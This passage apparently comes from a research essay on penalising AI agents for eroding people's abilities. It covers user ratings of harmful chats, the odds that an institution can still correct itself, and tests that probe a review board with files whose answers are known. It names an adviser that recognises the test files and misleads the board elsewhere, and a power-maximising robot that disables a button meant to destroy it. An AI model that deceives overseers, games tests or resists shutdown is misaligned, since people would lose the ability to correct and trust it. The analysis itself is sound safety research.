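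Users' approval was a poor guide to harm. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values. People seem to object when they regret what they did, but a person who still believes a falsehood sees nothing to object to. This is a problem for Turner's hope that approval would make an agent treat harm differently from help.

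Potential harm became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, because the people who leave ratings may have changed along with the models.

The study covers only one company's product. It looks at each conversation in isolation, so its figures for actual harm would miss a user who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. It also has no comparison group to show what the same people would have believed without Claude.

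The study's largest limitation as a basis for a penalty on lost ability is that it deliberately measures outcomes rather than capacities. In its example, a woman who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to draft her comment for a public consultation. If the draft misstates her position, the study counts this as a harm, even though she could still have written the comment herself. Measuring capacities would require following users for months and testing how well they judge evidence and make decisions without the assistant.

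### Whether an institution can still correct itself

Many of the abilities that prevent catastrophes belong to groups. No one can remove a government with a single vote or refuse a licence as a single member of a review board. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote to the 2026 paper that designers could measure a group's collective power by counting the goals its members can reach together, but don't develop the idea. The members of a five-person board can form 31 groups, and 100 people can form more than 10³⁰, so designers would have to choose which groups to measure. They couldn't sensibly choose courts and review boards without knowing what people need them for.

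An institution that has made a dangerous mistake needs to learn of it, let someone contest the decision, and reverse it before the harm occurs. Its ability to do so is roughly:

chance of correction = P(learn) × P(contest, having learned) × P(reverse in time, having contested)

Multiplying invented values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 gives a chance of 36%. If an agent persuades inspectors to ignore outside critics and the first value falls to 0.2, the chance drops to 9%. Every right of appeal still exists, so a measure based on ideal choosers would show no loss, as in the example of the patient and the doors.

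Official records would give misleading estimates of these numbers. A court that overturns 2% of the decisions it reviews may be dealing with careful officials or ignoring good appeals. It is more reliable to test an institution with cases whose answers the testers already know. Suppose a board receives ten files with a serious hidden fault and ten sound ones, and gets nine of each right. After a year with an AI adviser, it approves all the sound files but catches only four of the faulty ones. The penalty would reflect the five more faulty files it now misses, and its gain on the sound files would not reduce that penalty.

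The test can also detect lost trust because it includes sound files. If an adviser taught the board to doubt everything, the board might reject all ten faulty files but also seven of the sound ones, and a test with only faulty files would record this as an improvement.

This method avoids one of the main difficulties with scoring beliefs for accuracy, because the testers need to know only the answers for the test files, not whether the laboratory now before the board is safe. The experiment in which an AI tried to mislead 108 people during half-hour tasks suggests that such tests are practical, at least on a small scale.

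But a lie about one laboratory would not make the board worse at judging test files. The tests are suited to detecting a gradual loss of judgement, while detecting a single fatal deception would still require forecasting how the board will decide that case. The agent would also have to predict the test results before acting. If the adviser could recognise the test files, it might help the board honestly with those and mislead it about the rest.

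The ability to contest a decision is harder to measure, because the number of objections is a poor indicator of it. Anyone could comment on the net neutrality repeal, but the fake comments probably made the genuine ones harder to find. Testers could instead submit a few well-supported objections and record how long the agency takes to answer the evidence in them.

Any measure of reversal has to account for the time available. New York's Attorney General published the investigation of the 2017 comments in 2021, a delay that would be far too long after a laboratory accident. Requiring confirmation before an irreversible step is one way to gain time, and Heitzig and Potham analyse this for a single person. Suppose she gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of her goal by 1%. By their formula, her ability to get what she wants is 0.89 if the robot obeys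 at once and 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the added delay reduces it more than the extra check raises it.

Asking people to confirm a decision protects much less against deception than against accidental errors. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a board that believes a false safety summary will confirm its mistake every time it is asked.

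An institution may also need to get rid of the agent. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that maximises human power to let people pause it in most cases, but to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. They suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random, or even start reducing people's power, so that it has a reason to make people less dependent on it.

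A penalty could also measure what people can do without the agent. Suppose residents who asked the water authority whether their water was safe used to get the right answer 70% of the time. An AI then convinces them that the authority lies, so they ask the AI instead and get the right answer 99% of the time. A penalty measured with the AI available would be zero, because their ability has risen. But if the AI were removed, they would get the right answer only 20% of the time, so a penalty measured without it would count a loss of 50 percentage points.

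The same test would penalise an honest AI if the town had closed its own laboratory because the AI was more accurate. *Who's in Charge?* points out that losing a skill isn't always a loss of control, since people who navigate by GPS can manage without reading the stars. Whether the town has lost control depends on how likely the AI is to fail or lie, and on how quickly the residents could reopen the laboratory.
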